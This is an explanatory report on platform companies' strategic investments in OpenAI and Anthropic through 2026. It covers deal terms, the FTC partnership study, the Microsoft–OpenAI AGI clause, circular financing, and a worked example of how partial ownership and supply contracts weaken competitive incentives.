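# Strategic investment in frontier AI developers: its effects on competition, release pressure and safety

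## Who invests in whom, and what makes an investment strategic?

Frontier developers, or labs, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia have invested tens of billions of dollars in these two companies while selling them the computing capacity their models run on. Most of these investors also resell the models and build competing ones. The deals can therefore affect how hard investor and developer compete, how soon a developer releases a new model, and how much time and money it can spend making that model safe.

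The four investors are platform companies, meaning large technology companies that sell cloud computing, chips or access to many customers. Their stakes are strategic investments because each investor is also the developer's supplier, distributor, customer or rival. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, similarly describes the holders of the company's non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners".

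### Why the money came from companies that sell compute

Training a frontier model takes compute (chips, data centres and electricity), which a developer has to order long before the model can earn anything. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified, show that the company took in $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which was both OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its owners.

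Anthropic's figures for 2026 show, however, that a frontier developer can cover its running costs, at least for a while. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on sales of $11.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The blogger thezvi calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had a positive cash flow in the first half of the year and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

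At its current level, Anthropic's revenue would not cover the capacity it has ordered for later years. Asianet Newsable puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of September 30, 2026. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. Four quarters at that level would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments falling due, and the company also has staff and other costs to pay. Continued growth would close the gap, but suppliers want a credible buyer before they build. Anthropic had far less revenue in its early years, with only $2.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025, when Amazon had already been financing it for two years.

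Platform companies could afford the risk. Amazon reported $168.3 billion in cash from its operations in the year to September 2026. It expects capital spending of $220 billion for 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. That is more than six times OpenAI's total costs in 2025.

They also had a reason to invest that an ordinary shareholder lacks, because part of the money returns to them as orders. Quartz reports that when Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic in April 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. It also reports that part of Amazon's separate pledge to OpenAI consists of cloud services instead of cash. Suppliers can also lend to developers. The chip designer Broadcom is financing Anthropic's chip rent with $42 billion in notes, and the 9 percent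 interest accumulates instead of being paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Critics call such deals circular because the companies that put cash into a developer also get cash back from it.

### How a strategic investor differs from a venture fund

A venture fund pools other people's money, buys shares in young companies and profits by selling the shares for more than it paid. Menlo Ventures, for instance, put about $1 billion into Anthropic from 2023 onwards and built a stake worth some $14 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists investments totalling about $26 billion from nine financial investors, including Singapore's sovereign fund GIC. Amazon and Google together have paid in about $51 billion.

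The larger difference lies in where the return comes from. A strategic investor gains when the shares rise, as a fund does, but it also earns from its contracts with the developer, and it may lose sales of its own when the developer does well. Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI brought it $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, about 11 percent of its total. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, notes that this exceeded what Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising. It also comes close to everything that Microsoft had paid into OpenAI by that spring. (Revenue is not profit, of course, and Microsoft has to build and run the data centres.)

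Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are valuable in themselves, as well as a way to secure contracts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, estimates the two companies' combined paper gain at roughly $260 billion. Anthropic's minimum purchases from them come to about $231 billion over seven to ten years, before subtracting the cost of providing the service. By late 2026, Amazon and Google had as much money at stake in Anthropic's share price as in its cloud spending, though they could not have known this when they first invested.

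### Four roles in one company

Google plays every commercial role in the definition in its dealings with Anthropic. It is a supplier because Anthropic uses its custom chips and has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Google is also a distributor. When a business buys Claude through its Google Cloud account, Google bills the business, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Sales of this kind through Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

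All three companies are also customers of Anthropic. OpenAI sells to its investors too. According to its accounts, in 2025 Microsoft paid it $303 million and the Japanese group SoftBank paid it $867 million, together about 9 percent of its revenue. SoftBank's purchases alone are therefore enough to meet the definition of a strategic investor.

Google is also a rival, since it sells its own Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. Anthropic wrote in its final prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg, that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts of interest are hard to foresee or mitigate. For example, when a company chooses Claude over Gemini and buys it through Google Cloud, Google loses a Gemini customer, but it collects a fee, rents out more chips and sees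 its stake in Anthropic become slightly more valuable.

### The deals from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft made the first of the large deals in 2019, when it put $1 billion into the for-profit arm of OpenAI, then a small research lab that had begun as a nonprofit. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* recounts what followed. Microsoft became the exclusive provider of OpenAI's technology to businesses, and OpenAI could run only on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The relationship grew tense as OpenAI's need for compute exceeded what Microsoft could supply. In October 2025, after almost a year of difficult negotiation, the two companies restructured their relationship, leaving the original nonprofit with 26 percent of OpenAI and Microsoft with about 27 percent.

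Anthropic spread its dependence over several suppliers. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion and had put in $8 billion by the end of 2025. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google built up a stake of roughly 14 percent, which court documents made public. In late 2025 Microsoft committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion, and Anthropic pledged to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft had by then been allied with OpenAI for six years, and the deal made it a backer of one of OpenAI's closest competitors.

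Amazon, already an Anthropic investor, committed $50 billion to OpenAI early in 2026 as part of a $110 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. In April, Amazon also increased its investment in Anthropic, with the $5 billion mentioned above and up to $20 billion more to follow. Google followed within days, promising Anthropic $10 billion in cash at a valuation of $350 billion, up to $30 billion later, and 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet*.

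Anthropic then sought a stock market listing, announcing on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement. It filed the public version on October 26. In November it priced its shares at $83, above its indicated range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The offering raised $81.3 billion, including roughly $2 billion for co-founders who sold their own shares. Trading began on November 19 at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls the offering the largest initial public offering in history.

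Alongside the public sale, Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares at the same price to seven chosen buyers. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) lists them as Google and Nvidia, which took $10 billion each, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC. All seven sell chips or cloud computing, so even when the general public could first buy shares, about a quarter of the $107.3 billion raised came from Anthropic's own industry.

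### Stakes and pledges in late 2026

Headline sums often combine money an investor has paid with money it has only promised. The difference matters in these deals because many of the promises depend on milestones. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, Amazon will release its remaining $15 billion for Anthropic in $5 billion installments as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The table lists payments and pledges separately, with a dash where the source gives no figure.

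| Investor and developer | Share of the developer | Paid in | Pledged in total, payments included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 24% (September 2026) | $11.8 billion (March 2026) | $13 billion | Infobae; Bubbles |
| Amazon in OpenAI | – | – | up to $50 billion | Quartz |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6% (November 2026) | about $18 billion | up to $33 billion | Lichtenberg; Hindustan Times |
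| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% (November 2026) | about $33 billion | up to about $43 billion | Lichtenberg; NDTV Profit |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | under 5% | at least $10 billion | $20 billion | Technopolis News; Nolan |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | under 5% | at least its part of the $6 billion that five companies paid at the listing | $5 billion, plus that part | Technopolis News; Nolan |

Microsoft's share of OpenAI fell from about 27 percent in October 2025 to 25 percent in June 2026 and 24 percent in September. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave no reason for the latest drop. The sum listed as paid by Microsoft comes from its quarterly filing, which Bubbles excerpts. Amazon's pledge to OpenAI would have bought about 6 percent of the company if Amazon had paid all of it at the price of that funding round.

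The table shows Amazon's and Google's shareholdings in Anthropic as given in the final prospectus. They are slightly lower than the 14.7 percent for Amazon and 13.7 percent for Google in many press reports, which come from a preliminary prospectus. Amazon's economic interest is larger than its shareholding because it also holds convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If Amazon converted all of them, it would own 23.6 percent of Anthropic. Google's total consists of the $33 billion it has paid and about $10 billion of notes that it may still take up. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes.

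Amazon and Microsoft have each backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, although the two developers compete for the same customers. Amazon's position is more complicated than Microsoft's because it sells computing capacity to both developers, offers OpenAI's GPT-6 models alongside Anthropic's Claude models on its Bedrock service, and has its own Nova models.

Some of the strongest competitors, including Google, Meta and xAI, have no strategic investor. They are integrated developers, which train frontier models inside a larger business that pays for them. Google funds Gemini from within a group that spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, and it appears in the table only because it also finances a rival. Meta has its advertising income, and xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Investment from a cloud provider is therefore only one way to pay for frontier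 models, and developers without it can still have large contracts with their rivals. SpaceX rents capacity in its Colossus data centres to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, under an agreement that runs to May 2029 and that either side can end on 90 days' notice. The contract makes SpaceX a supplier to a competitor, but SpaceX would need to hold shares in Anthropic to be a strategic investor as well.

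## What does a platform company get for its money?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft bought stakes in the developers they supply. The contracts that came with these investments gave them benefits that a company that only rents out computing capacity, such as SpaceX, does not get. These include a share of the developer's revenue and information about its technology and accounts.

Most of what outsiders know about the early contracts comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two US agencies that enforce federal competition law. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their agreements and related internal documents, under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what its staff learned about three partnerships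 (Microsoft-OpenAI, Amazon-Anthropic and Google-Anthropic) from documents submitted up to September 2024. Staff left out many names and figures to protect trade secrets, so a finding about "one partnership" may concern any of the three.

### Terms of the three partnerships

Besides any gain on their shares, the investors can receive a percentage of the developer's sales, called a revenue share, even while the developer is losing money. The staff cite press reports that describe a revenue share in all three partnerships, which can include the developer's direct sales to its own customers. In internal documents, some of the companies also considered that the investor might one day buy the developer outright, though others were less receptive.

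Investors' influence over decisions varied by deal. In at least one partnership the cloud company's executives could advise the developer, and in at least one they received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Amazon has neither a seat nor an observer on Anthropic's board, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

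Several contracts restricted the developer's dealings with other cloud companies. Some gave the investor exclusive or preferential treatment. Others required parity, meaning the investor's cloud must get a model as early, and in as good a version, as the developer's own customers do. Under at least one contract, the developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on the investor's cloud, so a delay by the cloud company could hold up the developer's own launch.

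All three partnerships also included a compute commitment, a promise to buy a stated amount of computing capacity over several years. Google had reportedly invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic by January 2025, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. The FTC staff called this "circular spending" and suggested that it reduced what the investor stood to lose. One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investments and its cloud sales, but in the internal documents several companies appeared to treat the two as linked. One listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

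The investors also gained access to the developers' models, source code and training methods, sometimes with the right to sell products based on them. In at least one partnership, engineers could spend most of their time inside the other company. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing capacity and data to carry on the work alone.

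Cloud companies used this access for different purposes. In one document, a company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. An investment used this way prepares the investor to become a stronger rival. Elsewhere in the documents, executives agreed that it made little sense to pay for an internal model as well as an outside developer. Investing on that basis may remove a rival that would otherwise have existed.

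Finally, the investors learned a good deal about the developer's business. One received customer counts and weekly revenue trends. Another valued its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into AI's computing needs, because a cloud company must choose data centre sites and chips years before customers arrive.

In return, the developers received cash, technical help, access to the investors' business customers and, in some cases, training data. Some of their discounts on computing were much larger than those the cloud companies advertised, but the staff could not compare them with discounts other large customers had negotiated privately. Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI and described it in 2020 as one of the five most powerful publicly known.

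### Three concerns and two partial dissents

The staff identified three ways such terms might harm competition. One was by limiting access to scarce inputs. A cloud company that owns part of a developer has a reason to give that developer's rivals fewer chips or worse prices. Chips were scarce, and in 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of capacity. The developer's commitment to its investor can also deprive other cloud companies of a customer large enough to justify expansion. The staff raised a similar question about researchers, since few people know how to train the largest models.

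They were also concerned that a developer might find it hard to leave its investor's cloud. A developer that has promised to spend billions with one cloud company has less to spend with another, and it may have built its software around chips that only the investor offers. Amazon's and Google's own chips, for example, were then available only through their clouds. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving to Microsoft's Azure cloud 17 months after the two companies signed their first agreement.

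The remaining concern was the cloud companies' access to confidential information. All three develop their own models and run marketplaces for other developers' models, where they can see which ones customers use. One company's documents mentioned the risk that a cloud partner would "clone" a developer's research. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the cloud providers can still see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could affect how they allocate computing capacity.

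The staff did not try to establish whether any of this harm had occurred. For that reason, two of the agency's commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the chapter on possible effects, though both voted to publish the findings about the contracts. Each joined the other's statement. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. He advised readers to skip the chapter or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

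The staff had largely conceded the point by writing that an analysis of competitive effects was beyond their scope. But the objection does not undermine their account of the contract terms, and Ferguson shared part of their worry, writing that the agency must make sure large technology companies do not control AI innovators in order to blunt a competitive threat. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) asked whether contracts between these companies might include design requirements that restrict what consumers can say or read, a question the staff had not studied.

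### How Microsoft's contract with OpenAI changed

Microsoft got access to OpenAI's technology in return for its first $1 billion and the computing infrastructure it supplied. In 2023 the companies confirmed that Microsoft was the only cloud provider for all of OpenAI's research and products, as well as its API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software use a model. Microsoft's exclusive rights were to last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts that OpenAI's founders defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

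The exclusive arrangement had weakened by the summer of 2025, when OpenAI agreed to run some services on Google's cloud. Microsoft still had a right of first refusal, which let it take an order for new capacity before OpenAI could go to another supplier. Microsoft gave up this right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The table compares the main terms over time.

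| Term | 2019 to 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell | Azure only | API on Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Any cloud, with new products normally on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI | Exclusive until AGI, with access until 2032 even after AGI | Non-exclusive until 2032 |
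| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue, as reported in 2024 | Same share until an expert panel verifies AGI | Same share until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its Azure sales of OpenAI models, as later reported | No change announced | None |
| First refusal on new compute | Unnecessary while Microsoft was the only supplier | Ended | None |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to the panel | No effect on Microsoft's rights or payments |

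The October 2025 agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Until someone declared AGI, any model Microsoft built for this purpose with OpenAI's technology had to stay within a limit on computing power, which OpenAI (2025) described as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion at the time, roughly ten times what it had invested, so the company could lose some exclusive rights and still gain a great deal from OpenAI's growth.

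A deal with Amazon upset the agreement within months. In February 2026, alongside Amazon's $50 billion pledge, OpenAI made Amazon the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, its service for building and managing AI agents, and planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft feared that the arrangement violated its own contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The dispute never went to court. Nadella and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly negotiated new terms themselves over several weeks.

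In April, Microsoft lost its exclusive licence but stopped paying OpenAI a share of its Azure sales, and it will keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030. OpenAI can now serve customers through any large cloud provider. Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner and gets its products first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the capabilities they need.

*Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) quotes two analysts at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft about the new terms. Wes Miller thought the terms would help distract regulators worried about customers being locked in to Microsoft. David Berry pointed out that Microsoft could now choose the best models from several developers, while OpenAI would have to be among the best to attract cloud providers. In his view, the end of exclusivity gave OpenAI more places to sell but also more competition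 for a place on Microsoft's cloud.

### What the AGI clause did

OpenAI's founders had meant to develop AGI for everyone's benefit. The clause let OpenAI take Microsoft's money without promising Microsoft exclusive rights to AGI. But it also made a large payment depend on a scientific judgement, and for several years OpenAI made that judgement despite standing to gain from it.

A 20 percent revenue share comes to about $2.6 billion on OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and the amount would have grown with sales. Declaring AGI would also have allowed OpenAI to license its models to Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI therefore had a reason to set a low threshold for AGI, or at least to remind Microsoft during negotiations that it could declare it. However, an early declaration would have been risky, because Microsoft could have challenged it in court and OpenAI still depended on Microsoft for most of its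 computing.

Microsoft wanted a high bar for AGI, preferably a measurable one. It and OpenAI appear to have agreed on such a test in private. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that their contract counted a system as AGI only if it could also generate the maximum returns due to early investors, around $100 billion or more. OpenAI did not then expect its first annual profit until 2029. Such a test would have let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI could repay its backers in full, however capable the models had become.

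Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concludes that the clause favoured Microsoft. Without access to the original report, the article assumes that the $100 billion meant annual profit, whereas The Decoder describes a total return. The conclusion holds either way, because OpenAI was losing money and was far from both thresholds. It weakens the common view that OpenAI could use the clause to walk away from Microsoft whenever it liked.

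The October 2025 terms reduced what either side could gain from a dispute. An independent panel would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer end the payments on its own. Microsoft would keep access to models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not specify. It would still lose its exclusive rights and revenue share once the panel confirmed AGI, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would therefore still benefit financially if the panel confirmed AGI later, and OpenAI if it did so sooner.

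In April 2026 the companies replaced these conditions with dates and a cap on total payments. OpenAI's payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and neither company gains financially under the contract when a panel calls a model AGI. The cap could also change OpenAI's incentive to sell. If OpenAI expects to reach it well before 2030, the revenue share works much like a fixed debt, and an extra sale makes OpenAI finish paying sooner without raising the total it owes. The companies have not disclosed the cap, so outsiders cannot tell how likely this is.

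The clause probably never made OpenAI's researchers work faster, because a system that could do most economically valuable work would have earned far more than the clause saved in payments. Removing the clause matters more for control of the technology. It would have let OpenAI withhold its most powerful models from Microsoft, its largest outside investor. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, whatever those models can do.

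### Amazon's April 2026 deal with Anthropic

Amazon's first investment in Anthropic, of up to $4 billion in 2023, made its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic's primary cloud provider. Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, according to press reports cited by the FTC staff. When Amazon announced another $4 billion in November 2024, Anthropic also named AWS its primary training partner and agreed to use Amazon's chips for its largest models. AWS customers got an early period with each new Claude model when only they could adapt it with their own data.

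The deal of April 20, 2026 was much larger. Amazon invested the first $5 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, with up to $20 billion to follow. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS and in return secured up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity, including three generations of Trainium chips. The Decoder's *Amazon pours $33B into Anthropic* notes that Trainium still trailed Google's and Nvidia's chips on some workloads. Having a leading developer use the chips also helps Amazon improve them and persuade other customers to adopt them.

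Anthropic's prospectus later put the minimum spending commitment to Amazon at $110 billion through April 2036. If Anthropic spends less, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. So Amazon can plan on a decade of revenue, while Anthropic bears the risk of having ordered more than it needs.

The announcement described the $20 billion as "tied to certain commercial milestones". Each part of such a payment is called a tranche, and a milestone tranche becomes available only when an agreed condition is met. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* puts Amazon's total investment in the second quarter at $10 billion, so Amazon had already paid $5 billion of the $20 billion by the end of June, leaving $15 billion. This second payment probably came from an option to invest another $5 billion, which Amazon's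 quarterly report lists separately.

Accounts differ on who has to meet the remaining milestones. Mint describes them as computing-capacity targets for Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors, working from Amazon's quarterly report, describes a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers the capacity and closes 30 months after Anthropic's stock market listing, which would be about May 2029. Under the second description, the money would become available as Amazon finishes data centres and Anthropic starts being billed for them. Neither account mentions a revenue target or the release of a new model. These tranches therefore give Anthropic a reason to take capacity quickly, but no direct reason to release a model by a certain date.

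### Is the financing circular?

Amazon transfers $5 billion to Anthropic and receives non-voting shares. Anthropic then pays AWS for chips and data centres, and Amazon records those payments as cloud revenue. Anthropic uses the chips to run Claude and sells it partly through AWS, which keeps a fee. Reuters calculates that cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales made through them in 2025, or roughly $351 million.

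Critics say that a supplier can create its own sales in this way. If Amazon's money pays for Amazon's services, shareholders can learn little from the revenue about what independent customers want, and it may encourage companies to build too many data centres. The effect can look larger in the investor's accounts. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $74.2 billion at the end of March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and at $190.4 billion three months later, according to INDmoney. It had invested $18 billion by then. A fall in demand for Claude could therefore reduce the value of Amazon's stake and make a large customer less able to pay.

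These gains brought neither company any cash. About half of Amazon's stake in June consisted of convertible notes. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable to Amazon, which reported a profit on them, and became a larger liability for Anthropic, which recorded a corresponding loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that changes in the value of such notes and similar instruments produced $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026.

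The reply to the critics is that Anthropic needs the capacity and is using it. Anthropic said in April that it was running more than one million Trainium2 chips and that over 100,000 customers used Claude through AWS. It also said that rapid growth in demand had made its service slower and less reliable at busy times. This is the company's own account, but developers had also been complaining about Claude's performance. Anthropic would be unlikely to run short of chips if it had ordered them only to return an investor's money.

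A better test is how much of its computing bill Anthropic could cover from sales to customers. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic had $1.16 billion of revenue and spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, so investors had to pay for at least half of it. A year later revenue was $16.3 billion and the bill was $8.95 billion, so sales could have paid for all the computing and left $7.3 billion for staff and other costs. Some of that revenue came from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as customers, though most sales through their clouds are to other businesses.

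The size of the spending commitment also limits how circular the deal can be. In 2023 Amazon promised to invest $4 billion and Anthropic promised to spend the same amount, so Amazon could in principle have funded the entire order. The $25 billion in the 2026 deal would cover less than a quarter of the $110 billion minimum, and the first $5 billion would cover less than six months of spending at the average rate. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers, lenders or other investors. The gap is wider for Microsoft and OpenAI, since OpenAI's additional $250 billion order for Azure services is about 19 times what Microsoft had invested.

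The charge of circularity was therefore stronger in 2023 than it is now, at least for Amazon and Anthropic. The greater danger today is that a few buyers have promised to pay for capacity long before they know how much they will need. OpenAI's commitments made up 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders in early 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in December 2025 that the company could go bankrupt if its estimates of computing costs and revenue growth were even slightly wrong.

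A cloud company can limit its losses if a partner fails by reassigning the computing capacity. One company wrote in internal documents given to the FTC's staff that it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. That should work if a single developer fails because customers prefer a rival's models. It would be much harder after a general fall in demand for AI, when other customers would be cutting their orders too.

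## Does owning part of a rival weaken the incentive to compete with it?

When Amazon, Google or Microsoft loses a customer of its own AI models to a developer it partly owns, the company recovers some of that customer's value through its shares in the developer, its computing contract and its cut of the developer's sales. It may therefore try less hard to keep the customer.

### A claim on profits and a say in decisions

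Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, adapted the economics of mergers to cases where a company buys only part of a competitor. They distinguished financial interest, a claim on part of the rival's profits, from corporate control, the power to influence what the rival does. In a full merger, the buyer gets all of both. A partial stake can bring a large share of the profits with no influence, or a great deal of influence with only a small share of the profits.

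An investor with a purely financial stake in a rival developer sets the price of its own models and decides how much to spend on improving them. If it raises the price, some customers switch to the developer, and the investor receives a share of the profit the developer makes on them. Raising the price therefore costs the investor slightly less than it would without the stake.

The stake gives the developer's managers no direct reason to compete less with the investor. Their company owns no part of the investor, so it loses nothing by taking the investor's customers, and a shareholder without influence cannot make them hold back. The stake affects their decisions only indirectly. If it leads the investor to charge more, the developer has less reason to keep its own prices low.

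### What a lost customer costs

In an illustrative example, a platform company earns $10 on each customer of its own model. It raises its price slightly and loses some customers, 30 percent of whom go to a developer that also earns $10 per customer. This 30 percent is the diversion ratio, the share of a firm's lost customers who go to a particular rival.

A platform with no tie to the developer loses $10 for each customer who leaves. A 14.7 percent stake, close to Amazon's in Anthropic, returns 0.147 × 0.30 × $10, or $0.44 per lost customer. A 27 percent stake, Microsoft's holding in OpenAI in October 2025, returns $0.81.

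Suppose the developer also buys $4 of compute from the platform for each customer it serves, and the platform makes a 35 percent margin on it. The platform then earns $1.40 for each customer the developer gains, which averages $0.42 for each customer the platform loses. The compute contract therefore weakens the platform's incentive to keep its customers about as much as the 14.7 percent stake does. With both the stake and the contract, losing a customer costs the platform $9.14 instead of $10. This affects its pricing much as an extra cost of $0.86 per customer would, because the platform gives up income from the developer when it keeps a customer.

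Other contracts can have a larger effect. The table adds two cases, assuming that each customer pays the developer $20, of which the developer keeps $10 after all its costs. The sales fee is 16 percent, the rate Reuters calculated for Claude sales through cloud companies, and the revenue share is 20 percent, the rate OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft.

| Platform's tie to the developer | Income per customer the developer gains | Return per customer the platform loses |
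|---|---|---|
| 14.7% of the shares | $1.47 | $0.44 |
| 27% of the shares | $2.70 | $0.81 |
| $4 of compute at a 35% margin | $1.40 | $0.42 |
| 16% fee on sales through the platform's cloud | $3.20 | $0.96 |
| 20% share of all revenue | $4.00 | $1.20 |

A platform with the smaller stake, the compute contract and the sales fee would get back $1.82 per lost customer, a quarter of it from its shares. With the larger stake, the compute contract and the revenue share, it would get back $2.43, a third of it from its shares. Supply and sales contracts can therefore matter as much as equity, and a regulator who looked only at the size of the shareholding would miss most of the effect.

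However, the contracts do not always have their full effect. Another Claude customer brings Amazon no additional compute revenue until Anthropic needs more compute than the minimum it must pay Amazon for, though the customer does make Anthropic more likely to pay its bills. When chips are scarce, Amazon could also sell the same capacity to someone else. The sales fee applies only to customers who buy through the platform's own cloud, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments stop once they reach their cap.

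On the other hand, $4 may be too low for compute. According to figures in Hindustan Times, Anthropic spent about 55 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, which would be $11 for a customer paying $20. But that figure includes the cost of training new models, which does not rise with each customer, and Anthropic divides its spending among several suppliers.

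The example also counts only profits, but the investors' managers may care about share prices. If the stock market values a dollar of the developer's profit twice as highly as a dollar of the platform's, the managers might treat the $0.44 as $0.88.

### Why votes matter

With the same numbers, if the platform owned 14.7 percent of the developer and could also run it, each customer the developer turned away would cost the platform $1.47. If 30 percent of those customers then chose the platform's model, the platform would gain $3 per customer turned away. It would therefore profit by making the developer's product worse or more expensive.

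A full owner would behave differently, because it would lose the whole $10 on each customer the developer turned away and get back only $3. A small stake combined with strong control can therefore harm competition more than a complete merger.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so neither company can gain such control in the most direct way, by voting its shares. Fortune reports that Google's contract also caps its stake at 15 percent, so its shares could return at most $0.45 in the example.

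Still, "purely financial" is only an approximation. Executives at one or more of the cloud companies could advise the developer, and Anthropic relies on its investors for most of its computing capacity. A developer in that position might avoid antagonising an investor even if that investor has no vote.

### Stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft and Amazon have each backed both developers, which Storyboard18's *Anthropic prepares for 2026 IPO as AI rivalry intensifies* (2025) described as locked in a high-stakes race.

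When customers leave an investor's own models for rivals it partly owns, it recovers some of the lost profit through each stake, and these amounts add together. Suppose a platform owns 27 percent of one developer, which picks up 30 percent of the customers the platform loses, and 3 percent of another, which picks up 20 percent. If all three companies earn the same profit per customer, the platform gets back $0.81 of every $10 in lost profit through the larger stake and $0.06 through the smaller one. Adding the smaller stake therefore hardly changes how the platform prices its own models.

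Owning stakes in two rival developers has more effect on how the investor views competition between them. If Amazon owns 14.7 percent of Anthropic and 6 percent of OpenAI, and each developer earns $10 per customer, a customer who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI costs Amazon $1.47 and brings in $0.60. If both developers cut their prices and neither wins customers, Amazon loses on both stakes. As a shareholder, it would therefore prefer them to compete less hard.

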